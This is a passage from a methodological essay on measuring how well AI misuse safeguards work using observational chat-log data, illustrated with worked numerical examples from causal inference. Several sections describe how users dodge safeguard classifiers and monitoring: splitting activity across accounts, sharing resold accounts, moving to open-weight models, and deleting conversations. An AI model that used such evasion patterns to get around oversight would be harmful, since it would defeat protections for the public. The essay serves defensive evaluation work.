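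Adjusting for the whole text gave a worse estimate than ignoring the text. Removing the treatment paragraphs brought the estimate much closer to the truth, but removing too much put it back near its starting point. This is one simulation, and the researchers knew exactly which paragraphs to remove, so we can't use these numbers to predict the size of the bias in a real log. The problem was at least visible in the propensity scores, which clustered near 0 and 1 with the whole text because the text revealed who had received the treatment.

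Some leakage in chat logs would be easy to remove. For example, an analyst can delete a notice that the conversation has switched to another model, because the notice is fixed text. A user's second attempt after a block is harder to handle, because its wording is partly a result of the safeguard, but the decision to try again may also be evidence of intent. Daoud and colleagues suggest that when an analyst can't separate the two kinds of information, it may be better not to adjust for the text.

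Features logged before the index time can still be distorted if an earlier safeguard was already running. Suppose a company replaces its biology classifier in September and uses features from July and August. People whom the old classifier blocked in July may have changed how they write by September. If the new classifier tends to act on the same people, the features are less accurate proxies for intent in treated accounts than in untreated ones. The number of past refusals, which could otherwise be a good proxy, also partly depends on how the old classifier worked.

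Medical researchers avoid a similar problem by studying new users of a drug. Zhang and colleagues, for example, excluded patients who had already been treated for high blood pressure. A company could likewise study only each account's first encounter with any version of a safeguard. But after several years of safeguards, the active accounts that have never encountered one may be unusually cautious or rarely ask about sensitive subjects.

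Hindsight can also contaminate a feature when the outcome changes its recorded value. Suppose the log recorded every account's intent perfectly, but staff reviewed each account after a harmful event and labelled it malicious. About 180 ordinary accounts with a harmful event would then move into the malicious group. Nearly all of them are untreated, so the recorded risk among untreated malicious accounts would rise from 20% to 26%, while the risk among treated ones would hardly change. The adjusted ratio would be 0.39 instead of 0.5. Analysts can avoid this bias by storing the labels as they stood at the index time and ignoring later corrections, even when the corrections are more accurate.

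### Less harm or fewer detections?

A safeguard can also change how much harm the company notices. Let Y be true harm and Y* recorded harm. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) calls the outcome's measurement error nondifferential if

P(Y* | A, Y, C) = P(Y* | Y, C)

where C now stands for the measured covariates. In other words, once the true outcome and the covariates are known, the treatment provides no further information about what the company records. The condition fails if the treatment affects the record in some way other than through harm itself, for instance because a triggered safeguard sends the account to a human reviewer.

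Suppose the company detects half of the harmful events on accounts without the safeguard and 90% of those on accounts with it, and never raises a false alarm. Then

recorded ratio = true ratio × (detection rate with safeguard / detection rate without safeguard)

If a safeguard halves harm but closer monitoring of treated accounts raises detection from 50% to 90%, the recorded ratio would be 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9, even with perfect adjustment for intent. The safeguard would seem to do almost nothing. If the safeguard instead taught users to avoid notice, so that detection fell from 50% to 25%, the recorded ratio would be 0.25. Closer monitoring of treated accounts therefore makes a safeguard look less effective than it is, and better hiding by treated users makes it look more effective.

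False alarms matter even when they are equally common in both groups, because real harm is rare. If the company detected every harmful event but also wrongly recorded one for 0.5% of the remaining accounts, adjusting perfectly for intent would give a ratio of 0.65. The ratio would be even higher if false alarms were more common in the treated group.

Only one misuse case in Anthropic's threat report involved Fable or a model in the same class as Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without permission. The stronger safeguards on these models may have stopped or deterred attackers, but attackers may also have preferred Anthropic's less protected models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the misuse. Fable had also been available only since June, while the cases go back to December, and Anthropic chose the cases because they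 were notable. The lack of other cases therefore can't show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

The problem is harder to see when one classifier provides the features, triggers the safeguard and counts the harm. A novelist's questions about burglary could raise the account's risk score, trigger the safeguard and then count as a harmful event. The features would predict recorded harm well, and the analyst might conclude that they capture intent when they only reproduce the classifier's mistake. An attacker whom the classifier never detects would appear in the log as a harmless account without the safeguard, so the study would measure the effect only on misuse that the classifier detects.

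A different classifier for the outcome helps only if it makes different mistakes. It is better to have people review a random sample of accounts from both groups without knowing which ones encountered the safeguard. This can reveal a difference in detection rates, but it takes a lot of work because missed events are rare. If the company misses half of the events among untreated accounts in the running example, reviewers would find only about three missed events per thousand accounts. They would also need evidence of harm beyond what users wrote, such as reports from victims.

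### When an account isn't a person

Using the account as the unit of analysis works best if each account belongs to one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its models. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An analysis that treated them as independent users would produce confidence intervals that were much too narrow, because the accounts served the purposes of only three organisations.

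Spreading activity over many accounts also weakens the features. Suppose each suspicious conversation has a 15% chance of setting off the flag. A person with ten such conversations in one account has an 80% chance of being flagged, the same as in the running example. If the person spreads them over ten accounts, each account has only a 15% chance. If only people who have encountered the safeguard open extra accounts, the loss of detection is differential.

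Resold access creates the opposite problem, with many people using one account. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in China who forward their customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Customers who share an account may have different intents. If 5% of customers have harmful intent, an account shared by 50 random customers has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. One customer's requests may determine most of the logged features, while another customer triggers the safeguard and a third causes harm. The country on the account also reveals little about where the customers are.

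In a study of accounts, resale usually makes the features weaker proxies for intent, which tends to leave the adjusted estimate closer to the crude one. But the direction is uncertain if resellers meet the safeguard more often just because they send more requests. Most of their customers may be harmless people who can't get access legally. Heavy traffic would then explain part of the difference between the groups, so it would make sense to adjust for it even though it doesn't measure intent.

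When one person uses several accounts, companies can partly correct for this by grouping accounts that share payment details or devices and treating each group as one user. Grouping is unlikely to catch everyone, and the people with the strongest reason to separate their accounts will be the hardest to group. It also can't separate the customers of a reseller, but an analyst can at least report the results with and without suspected reseller accounts.

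### Where do blocked users go?

Blocked users may continue in another account or with another company's model. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Agency officials said attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or API access from illegal resellers. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported that open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading companies' models. Attackers therefore have more choices outside monitored services.

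Neither article measures how many people switched to open models because of a safeguard. Attackers might have chosen these models anyway because they are cheap. But given what the articles report, it is risky to assume that a blocked attacker gives up.

Switching to another account on the same service breaks the assumption that an account's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Suppose one person has two accounts, neither of which would encounter the safeguard on the first day. If the second account is blocked the next day, the person may do more with the first account. The first account's outcome without the safeguard, Y(0), then depends on whether the second is blocked, so it does not have a single value.

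Harm that moves to untreated accounts can have a large effect on the estimate. In the running example, the safeguard prevents 300 harmful events on accounts with harmful intent. Suppose half of these events, 150, happen anyway on the same people's untreated accounts, and that the log records everyone's intent. The number of events on untreated accounts with harmful intent rises from 400 to 550. The adjusted ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.38, so the safeguard appears to prevent 62% of harmful events. When the events that moved are counted, it prevents only 26% of the harm that the treated accounts would otherwise have caused. The comparison counts each displaced event in the safeguard's favour twice, once as a missing event in the treated group and once as an extra event in the untreated group.

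A randomised experiment would have the same problem if it assigned the safeguard to accounts rather than people. Grouping linked accounts would reduce the error, but only for accounts the company can link.

If people move to another company's model, the harm they cause there doesn't appear in the log. Suppose 60% of the events that the safeguard prevents on treated accounts happen elsewhere instead. After perfect adjustment, the log still gives a ratio of 0.5, which is correct for harm on the service, but the ratio for harm anywhere is 0.8. The company can't correct this with more features from its own logs, because they don't show what people did after they left. It can record how many treated users stop using the service, but a user who leaves in frustration looks the same as one who continues an attack elsewhere. Outcomes from outside the service, such as reports from victims, would cover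 harm both on the service and elsewhere, but they are often hard to connect to an account.

### Conversations missing from the log

Users who stay may still delete conversations or choose settings that prevent the company from storing them. If an analyst treats missing history as a lack of suspicious activity, deletion has the same effect as concealment. Suppose half of the treated accounts with harmful intent delete whatever set off the flag. The flag then catches 40% of them instead of 80%, and the adjusted ratio rises from 1.8 to 3.1, as in the earlier table. This can happen even if every feature describes activity before the index time, because users can delete the records of that activity afterward.

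Dropping accounts with missing history affects the estimates differently depending on who deletes conversations. Suppose half of the people with harmful intent delete conversations, regardless of whether they met the safeguard or caused harm, and nobody else does. An analyst who knows intent still gets a ratio of 0.5, but the average effect among the remaining accounts is a fall of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the full population.

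The problem is worse when people delete the evidence of harm and those who met the safeguard do so more often, because they know the company is watching. If half of the treated accounts with a harmful event disappear from the study, but only 20% of the untreated ones do, the ratio falls to about 0.3 and the safeguard looks much more effective than it is. If people who never met the safeguard delete more evidence, it looks less effective than it is.

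The company could calculate the features on a fixed schedule, while the conversations still exist, and keep only simple counts. It may do so only if its promises to users allow it, and keeping detailed features of a conversation a user asked it to erase would defeat the purpose of the request. A more modest step is to record how often an account deleted conversations before the index time and use that as a feature. The analyst can also compare the share of missing history between treated and untreated accounts with similar features. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the estimate, but a small one wouldn't rule out bias, because the groups may still differ in who deletes conversations and what they delete.

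## Do methods designed for imperfect proxies do better?

LSPS treats a flag as a fact about the user, so the flag's errors bias the estimate. Other methods allow for errors in the proxies. Some use a second proxy to correct for the errors of the first, and others measure the errors on a sample of accounts whose true intent the analyst knows. In the running example, both approaches can recover the correct risk ratio of 0.5 even when ordinary adjustment for the same flags gives an estimate far from it, but they need assumptions that LSPS does not.

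### Two proxies with different roles

Proximal causal inference uses two proxies for the same unmeasured confounder. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about flu vaccination. People differ in how readily they seek medical care, which affects both whether they get a flu shot and whether they end up in hospital with flu. One proxy for this tendency is a person's record of annual check-ups, which should have no direct effect on flu. Another is hospital treatment for injuries, which a flu shot can't prevent. This second proxy is a negative control outcome, which LSPS studies use to detect bias and proximal causal inference uses to help remove it.

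Call the first kind the treatment-side proxy, Z, and the second the outcome-side proxy, W. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, require that

W ⟂ (Z, A) | U and Z ⟂ Y | A, U

W must be unrelated to both the safeguard and Z among accounts with the same intent. Z must be unrelated to harm among accounts with the same intent and safeguard status. Intent must account for all the unmeasured confounding, and overlap must hold for each kind of intent.

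The proxies also have to carry enough information about intent, which is the completeness condition. For Z, it requires that within each treatment group, the only function g(U) with

E[g(U) | Z = z, A = a] = 0 for every z

is g = 0. A similar condition links Z and W. If all three variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder. With yes/no variables, it is enough that Z and W are correlated in both treatment groups, which an analyst can check.

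The analyst then looks for a bridge function h(w, a) that satisfies, for every a and z,

E[Y | A = a, Z = z] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(W = w | A = a, Z = z)

The log supplies everything in this equation except h. The average outcome if every account had treatment a is then

E[Y(a)] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(W = w)

Suppose the log in the running example contains two flags with independent errors, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. One serves as Z and the other as W. The analyst can observe the following figures without knowing anyone's intent.

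| | Share that W also flags | Risk of a harmful event |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguard, flagged by Z | 67.6% | 8.36% |
| With safeguard, not flagged by Z | 9.7% | 0.72% |
| Without safeguard, flagged by Z | 25.4% | 5.59% |
| Without safeguard, not flagged by Z | 5.4% | 0.30% |

The first two rows give two equations with two unknowns:

0.676 h(1, 1) + 0.324 h(0, 1) = 0.0836

0.097 h(1, 1) + 0.903 h(0, 1) = 0.0072

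Before rounding, the solution is h(1, 1) = 0.1264 and h(0, 1) = −0.0056. The other two rows give 0.2528 and −0.0112. W flags 8.75% of all accounts, so the average risks are

with the safeguard: 0.0875 × 0.1264 + 0.9125 × (−0.0056) = 0.595%

without it: 0.0875 × 0.2528 + 0.9125 × (−0.0112) = 1.19%

The ratio is 0.5, which is correct. Adjusting for the same two flags as ordinary features gives 1.15.

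Bridge values can be negative, unlike risks, because only their average for each kind of intent has to equal the true risk. For example, W flags 80% of accounts with harmful intent, so their average bridge value with the safeguard is 0.8 × 0.1264 + 0.2 × (−0.0056) = 0.10, which matches their true risk of 10%.

Miao and colleagues also write the yes/no case as a weighted average, which helps show why the method works. Ordinary adjustment for Z gives flagged accounts a weight of 8.75% and unflagged accounts 91.25% in both treatment groups. After this weighting, 13% of the treated group still has harmful intent, compared with 2.8% of the untreated group. The two-proxy formula instead uses weights that make W equally common in both groups. Since W is related to treatment and Z only through intent, these weights also bring harmful intent to 5% in both. The weights for flagged and unflagged accounts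 are 16.9% and 83.1% in the untreated group, and −1.6% and 101.6% in the treated group. The weight on flagged treated accounts is negative because 6.2% of even the unflagged treated accounts have harmful intent, so reaching 5% requires extrapolating beyond them.

The analyst never needs to know how accurate either flag is, but the estimate is less precise. With 100,000 accounts, the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 if the log recorded intent.

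The method can also work when blocked users learn to avoid the flag used as Z, because Z may depend on the treatment. If Z flags only 40% of the treated accounts with harmful intent, adjusting for it as an ordinary feature gives a ratio of 3.1, but the two-proxy formula still gives 0.5. If Z flags only 5% of them, it carries no information about intent among treated accounts, the first two equations become identical, and the method fails. W cannot be a flag that blocked users learn to avoid, because its errors must not depend on the treatment.

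Sometimes the proxies have too few categories for estimating the effect but enough for testing whether there is one. If intent and W each have three levels, a yes/no Z has too few categories for the bridge equation. Miao and colleagues show that the analyst can still test the hypothesis that the safeguard has no effect at any level of intent.

### What happens if the flags share errors?

The result depends heavily on the flags making independent errors. Suppose they always agree on some share of accounts and make independent errors on the rest.

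| Share of accounts on which the flags always agree | Ratio with both flags as ordinary features | Ratio from the two-proxy formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| All | 1.82 | 1.82 |

Shared errors make W look like a better guide to intent than it is, so the formula corrects too little. When the flags always agree, it reduces to ordinary adjustment for a single flag. The 40% row corresponds to an error correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found between language models. In this example the two-proxy formula is never worse than ordinary adjustment, but at that level of correlation it still makes a protective safeguard look harmful. An analyst can't tell from the log which row applies, because checking whether the flags agree too often among accounts with the same intent requires knowing the intent.

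### Can text supply both proxies?

Chen and colleagues get both proxies from text. Two different language models, given no labelled examples, each read a separate piece of text from before the treatment and answer a yes/no question about the patient's condition. One model's answer serves as Z and the other's as W. A linear regression predicts W from the treatment, Z and the measured confounders, and a second regression uses this prediction in place of W to estimate the effect.

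The analyst first calculates the odds ratio between the two answers, given the measured confounders. The confidence interval must lie above 1, since otherwise at least one answer probably contains little information about the condition. It must also lie below a limit the analyst chooses, because a very strong association suggests shared errors. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 2.

In simulated data with a true effect of 1.3, taking the two proxies from separate pieces of text gave estimates of 1.304 with one model and 1.343 with two. Taking both from the same piece gave 1.430 and 1.407, and neither interval contained the true effect. Chen and colleagues also estimated effects from their hospital notes, using simulated treatments and outcomes. They report three combinations of diagnosis and notes in detail. With two models, two of the three passed the diagnostic, and both had low bias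 and intervals that contained the true effect. Adjusting for one model's answer as though it were the diagnosis gave a large bias in all three. The diagnostic also rejected a test on hypertension, where the models were right only about half the time.

These results support the method for weak proxies, but an odds ratio limit of 2 would reject good ones. In the running example, the two flags are valid, and their odds ratio is 10.5 because both are fairly accurate. If the flags always agreed on 10% of accounts, their odds ratio would be 15. An analyst would already need to know how accurate the flags are to tell that 10.5 is acceptable and 15 is too high.

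Chen and colleagues also assume that the text does not itself affect the treatment. Chat logs differ from hospital notes here, because a chat message can trigger the safeguard. Any text used for W must therefore be text the classifier did not act on, such as an older conversation on another subject. Information from outside the chats, such as messages to customer support, might be better still.

To help with this choice, Ai and Shan (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Unmeasured Confounding and Proxies*, suggest using outcomes from before the treatment as W, since the treatment can't have affected them. In the running example, adjusting for the record of earlier harmful events as an ordinary feature left the ratio at 3.0. Using the record as W and the flag as Z gives a ratio of 0.5 (interval roughly 0.35 to 0.71). A scarce record can therefore be much more useful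 as W than as an ordinary feature. But the record must not influence exposure, so this approach would fail if the classifier considered an account's history or the company had banned the worst offenders.

For Z, Ai and Shan suggest variables measured after the outcome. They cite a study of air pollution and hospital admissions that used later pollution readings, which earlier admissions can't have affected. Such variables are harder to find with a chatbot because a harmful event may change what the user does next or lead the company to restrict the account.

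If a user's job influences the conversations behind both proxies, the analyst can treat it as part of the confounder. But two kinds of intent and two kinds of job make four combinations, so each proxy then needs at least four categories. An account with only one conversation has no other conversation to supply a second proxy. The method is therefore most promising for established accounts with varied use, or where the company has relevant information that isn't an input to its classifier.

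### Which features are valid proxies?

Unlike LSPS, proximal inference requires the analyst to choose each proxy's role in advance, and this choice can change the estimate a great deal. In *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*, Kottler and Cochran (2026) used 7,081 emergency visits by people aged 65 or over with chest pain to estimate how hospital admission affected the risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Their eight proxies, which included heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, had no obvious division into Z and W, so they tried every even split. The estimated increase in risk ranged from 4.4 to 17.2 percentage points across the splits.

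Using every feature as a proxy also has drawbacks. Ai and Shan note that a rich set of proxies makes completeness more plausible, but irrelevant ones reduce precision. With continuous proxies, the bridge equation is also ill-posed, so small errors in the estimated inputs can cause large errors in the solution.

Kottler and Cochran avoid assigning roles by using factor analysis, which explains the proxies and the treatment by a few hidden factors. They estimate each patient's factors from the proxies and the treatment together, then include the estimates in the outcome regression. The flag Z in the running example shows why this can work. Suppose the model correctly infers that 83% of flagged treated accounts and 6.2% of unflagged treated accounts have harmful intent. The risks in these two groups are 8.36% and 0.72%. A straight line through the two groups, plotting risk against the share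 with harmful intent, gives the true risks of 10% when everyone has harmful intent and 0.1% when nobody does.

Inferring such shares without labels requires several proxies that are related only through the hidden factors. In Kottler and Cochran's simulations, accuracy improved markedly as proxies were added, up to three per factor. With at least three, their method was more accurate than ordinary regression and weighting, and proximal inference matched its accuracy at about eight. When they treated a direct confounder as a proxy, their estimates were more biased than those of ordinary regression.

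The chest pain results were less conclusive. Ordinary regression estimated that admission raised the risk by 7.4 points, while the factor method estimated that it lowered the risk by 2.1 points. Kottler and Cochran consider the fall more consistent with earlier research and clinical expectations, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.2 points to a rise of 10.9. For a chatbot, the factor method's advantage over LSPS is that it allows for errors in the features. However, it assumes normally distributed factors and linear relationships, which fit yes/no flags and rare harm poorly.

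*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) keeps the two roles but allows some treatment-side proxies to be invalid. A candidate for Z is invalid if, for example, it affects the outcome directly. The analyst doesn't need to know which candidates are valid, only to assume that at least a certain number are, and this number can be less than half. The method uses only patterns in the treatment and the candidates that average to zero no matter which candidates are invalid, so the invalid candidates' direct effects cancel.

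Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with one valid and one invalid candidate. Ordinary doubly robust adjustment had a bias of 0.16 for a true effect of 2. Proximal inference with the invalid candidate as Z had a bias of 0.26, so using a badly chosen proxy was worse than ignoring the unmeasured confounder. Their own method had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time.

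They also reanalysed a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. Ordinary adjustment suggested the procedure shortened survival over the first 30 days by 1.17 days, and standard proximal inference gave 1.66 days. With eight candidate proxies, the new method's main estimates ranged from 1.20 to 1.41 days, depending on how many proxies they assumed to be valid. They would expect this stability if the assumptions held, but the intervals are wide enough to include all these estimates, and nobody knows the true effect.

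The method needs a stronger version of completeness, and every outcome-side proxy must still be valid. It also assumes that an invalid proxy's direct effect on the outcome doesn't change with the treatment. A safeguard that halves every risk would violate this, because an invalid proxy that added two percentage points to the risk of harm without the safeguard would add only one with it.

Xie and colleagues try to find valid proxies from the data. One of their two algorithms uses the recognisable pattern that a few hidden confounders leave in the covariances between variables, and the other uses departures from a normal distribution. Both algorithms have proofs of correctness for linear models with continuous variables, but they are hard to apply to chat logs, where most features and the outcome are yes/no variables. The analyst also has to know or estimate the number of hidden confounders,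 and needs that many proxies of each kind. If intent, skill and occupation all confound the comparison, the analyst needs three proxies of each kind.

### Balancing features that the model has not seen

The newest of these methods, from *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026), is the closest to LSPS. It divides the proxies into blocks, holds one block out, and learns a summary of the remaining features that makes treated and untreated units alike on the held-out proxies. The analyst then adjusts for the summary in the ordinary way, without solving a bridge equation or assigning roles to the proxies. The held-out check resembles the one in which researchers hid all diagnoses from an LSPS model and then tested whether the diagnoses were balanced, but Jung adds conditions under which passing the check removes confounding.

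The held-out block may be linked to treatment only through the hidden confounder and the retained features. It must also reflect every difference in the confounder that affects the outcome. If nobody knows which block meets these conditions, the algorithm tries many splits, discards those it can't balance, and takes the answer that the largest group of remaining splits gives.

Jung tested proximal balancing on simulated data in which three of five blocks were valid. In one version, where every proxy was an image and the true effect was 1, it had an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.31 for adjusting for all the features. On three benchmarks with real background variables and simulated proxies, it was the most accurate method on one and among the three most accurate on the others. Proximal methods did well when Jung gave them the correct roles and much worse with the wrong ones.

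But with weak proxies, this method can only detect the problem. In the running example, suppose the analyst holds out W and keeps Z. Among accounts that Z flags, W flags 67.6% of the treated and 25.4% of the untreated. No summary of Z can balance W, so the algorithm would reject the split, even though the two-proxy formula gives the right answer from the same data. Exact balance requires the retained features to capture nearly everything about intent that affects exposure, a condition close to pinpointability. Jung's bound for approximate balance depends on a factor that the analyst can't observe. The vote among splits can also fail if many invalid splits agree, as they might if a novelist's interest in burglary influenced every block of features.

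### Correcting errors with a labelled sample

If a company could learn the true intent behind some accounts, it could measure a flag's error rates directly. It would then need only one proxy. In the running example, the flag marks 2,875 of the 12,500 treated accounts. If N of these 12,500 have harmful intent, then

0.8N + 0.05(12,500 − N) = 2,875

so N is 3,000. The same calculation for the 309.5 harmful events, of which 240.5 come from flagged accounts, shows that accounts with harmful intent caused 300. Repeating both steps for the untreated accounts recovers all the true counts, and the ratio is 0.5.

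Lee and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification*, used this approach to study whether a heart ultrasound reduces deaths among intensive care patients with sepsis. Smoking might affect both the use of ultrasound and survival, but the structured records did not include it. They trained a language model on 398 clinical notes that lung specialists had labelled, then measured its errors on another 101. The model classified 86.1% of these correctly but identified only four of 11 current smokers. They applied it to the notes of 4,735 sepsis patients and corrected the result by inverting the matrix of error rates.

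The corrected odds ratio for death was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.98. Earlier analyses without smoking status had given 0.64 to 0.84. The true effect is unknown, so the study can't show that the correction brought the estimate closer to it. It does show that a small labelled sample makes the estimate less precise. The interval was 0.87 to 0.90 when Lee and Wood-Doughty resampled only the sepsis patients, but 0.77 to 0.98 when they resampled only the 101 labelled notes.

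A safeguard study would be even more sensitive to errors in these estimates because harmful intent is rare. Suppose the flag's true specificity is 95%. The corrected ratio would be 0.70 if the labelled sample gave an estimate of 96%, and 0.25 if it gave 94%. Measuring specificity to within one point would take about 1,800 accounts without harmful intent. A random sample of that size would include fewer than 100 accounts with harmful intent, so the flag's sensitivity would still be uncertain by about eight points. Overestimating sensitivity by eight points would give a ratio of 0.73. The company could label a larger share of flagged accounts and weight the results to match the full population, but it would still need to label enough unflagged accounts to find the attackers that the flag misses.

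The labels must also describe intent itself. In the smoking study, "unknown" was one of the four labels, and it was the correct answer for 63 of the 101 test notes. The correction therefore recovered a specialist's reading of the note, which doesn't always show whether the patient smoked. Similarly, staff who label accounts by reading chats would record their interpretation of the chats rather than the users' actual intent. Better evidence would come from outside the text, such as criminal investigations, verified employment or confidential interviews with users who agree to take part. Each source has gaps. For example, investigations miss people who were never caught, and few attackers would volunteer for an interview.

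Lee and Wood-Doughty assume that the classifier's error rate is the same in the labelled notes as in the sepsis patients' notes, and that it doesn't depend on treatment, outcome or other characteristics. They suggest labelling some of the sepsis patients' own notes to relax the first assumption. A company should likewise label a sample from the period and service under study, including accounts with and without the safeguard. It can then measure each group's error rate separately, in case blocked users write more carefully. The two-proxy method has to assume that two flags don't tend to make the same mistakes, and even a sample too small for a precise correction could show whether that's true.

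## How can an estimate from logs be checked, and what designs could replace it?

Labels of users' true intent are expensive, but a company without them can still look for bias by running its whole analysis on a question whose answer it already knows. If the answer comes out wrong, the estimate for the safeguard is probably wrong too. Passing such a check doesn't prove that the estimate is good, so a company that needs a dependable figure may have to assign the safeguard at random.

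### Negative controls for chat logs

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. After adjustment, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of hospital admission for flu after the flu season, but also a 17% lower risk of admission for injuries. The vaccine can't prevent injuries, so the adjustment had evidently missed something. The study's other negative control was admission for flu before the season, when hardly any virus was circulating.

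For a safeguard, the equivalent of flu before the season is harm before the company switched the safeguard on. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that policy researchers use the same idea when they look for a law's "effect" before the law existed. In the running example, suppose the company logged harm over an equally long earlier period. The accounts that later met the safeguard would have had 7.6 times the others' risk of harm in that period, although the correct ratio is 1. Adjusting for the single flag lowers the ratio only to 3.6. The analyst can therefore tell, without knowing anyone's intent, that the flag has not captured it.

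Earlier harm is a valid control only if users had not yet reacted to news of the safeguard. It must also not have influenced later exposure, a condition that also applies when it serves as an outcome-side proxy. The analyst has to leave it out of the propensity model, because once the model has balanced a feature, the analyst can't use it to detect a difference between the groups. Leaving it out can weaken the model, since past harm can be a useful feature. One compromise is to use older harm as a feature and reserve harm from the last month before launch as the control.

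A company can also run the new classifier for a few weeks before launch without blocking anything, and record which requests it would have blocked. Since no requests are blocked, any difference in later harm between accounts with and without a recorded trigger is bias. This is the more convincing test because it uses the same index time as the real study.

Harm in another domain corresponds to the injuries in the flu study. If the safeguard covers hacking advice, the control might be harassment. Shi and colleagues recommend checking that the treatment can't affect the control, that the control shares the confounding of the main outcome, and that it is common enough to reveal a bias. Harassment could fail each of these checks. The safeguard could affect it, for example, because a blocked user may leave the service and so have fewer chances to harass anyone there. With a safeguard like Fable's,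 the rest of the conversation goes to a weaker model, which may also respond differently to requests for abusive messages.

The other two problems can make a biased study look sound. Suppose harassment follows in 0.6% of accounts with harmful intent and 0.2% of the others. Without adjustment, the control ratio would be 1.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.99 to 2.01. An analyst might report no significant evidence of confounding, even though confounding inflates the main result 7.6-fold.

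Analysts sometimes also use a control to correct the estimate. Shi and colleagues show that when the control is the outcome's own earlier value, this correction can reduce to the difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the earlier gap between the groups from the later one. In the running example, the risk gap was 4.3 percentage points before the safeguard and 1.8 points afterwards. This 2.5-point fall is the correct effect on the treated. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the safeguard. If half of the users with harmful intent had developed it only after the earlier period, the earlier gap would have been 2.1 points, and the estimated reduction in risk would have been only 0.3 points.

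### What does a passed check establish?

An analyst with many control outcomes can count the false alarms, meaning the controls that show a significant result. Li and colleagues did this with 160 control outcomes in their study of blood pressure drugs, alongside the usual check of balance. With no bias, a 5% test should flag about eight of the 160, but a count that low doesn't rule out a confounder that all the controls miss.

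*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) explains that failing to find bias is weak evidence that there is none, because there may be too little data to detect it. The paper contrasts this kind of falsification test with an equivalence test, in which the analyst assumes the bias is too large unless the data rule that out. For example, a company could tolerate control ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 and trust a control only if its whole confidence interval lies in that range. The harassment control would fail this test. Equivalence testing needs more data, but it prevents a study from passing just because its sample is small.

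Some tests check only part of the analysis. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* uses artificial treatments that have no effect on the outcome but depend on the measured features in much the same way as the real treatment. If the analysis still finds an effect, the LASSO model has not fully adjusted for the logged features. Passing the test gives no evidence about whether intent still confounds the estimate, because the test assumes no unmeasured confounding.

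*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) offers a test for unmeasured confounding that needs no randomised data. It uses data from several environments, which for a chatbot might be countries. The test assumes that the way features affect treatment and the way they affect the outcome vary independently across environments. An unmeasured confounder can make them appear to vary together. The method detected confounding in simulated and real data, and it works even if the environment itself affects the outcome. However, the test could give false alarms on chat logs. If a company adapts its classifier to each country and also uses it to count harm, exposure and recorded harm will vary together for reasons unrelated to intent.

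### Hiding a known predictor

An analyst of chat logs could also leave a known predictor out of the propensity model and check whether matching still balances it, as Zhang and colleagues describe for blood pressure. The omitted predictor could be the number of requests that the chatbot refused before the safeguard existed.

The result depends on how the hidden feature relates to the remaining ones. Suppose the log contains two of the flags from the running example. If their errors are independent, hiding one and matching on the other leaves a large imbalance, which is a correct warning. If the two flags always agree, the hidden one will be perfectly balanced, even though the two together are no better than one. The test is therefore easiest to pass when the features are redundant and least useful.

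A better test is to withhold a whole source of information, such as everything from customer support. Using information that never enters the log is better still. If a few thousand users answered a confidential survey about why they use the chatbot, the analyst could check whether matched groups gave similar answers. Few attackers would answer honestly, so a survey suits safeguards for distress better than safeguards for hacking.

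Balance on measured features is better evidence that two groups are comparable in an experiment than in an observational study. When chance assigns the groups, similar measured features are a sign that the assignment worked, and a working assignment balances unmeasured features too. In a matched study, the measured features are similar because the analyst matched on them. *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* warns that the assumption that unobserved characteristics are also balanced can't be tested and isn't always true. In the running example, weighting on the flag balances the flag exactly but leaves harmful intent much more common in the treated group.

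### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis takes for granted that something is missing and calculates how much it could matter. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend earlier results for linear regression, including work by Cinelli and Hazlett, to the flexible models used in machine learning. Their bound on the bias is

|true effect − estimate| ≤ |ρ| × √R²_Y × √[R²_D / (1 − R²_D)] × S

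- R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing confounder explains.
- R²_D measures how much better the confounder would make predictions of treatment. For the average effect, it is based on the gain in average precision, where precision is one divided by the variance.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that leaving out the confounder causes in the outcome model and in the treatment weights.
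- S is a scale factor that the analyst can calculate from the data.

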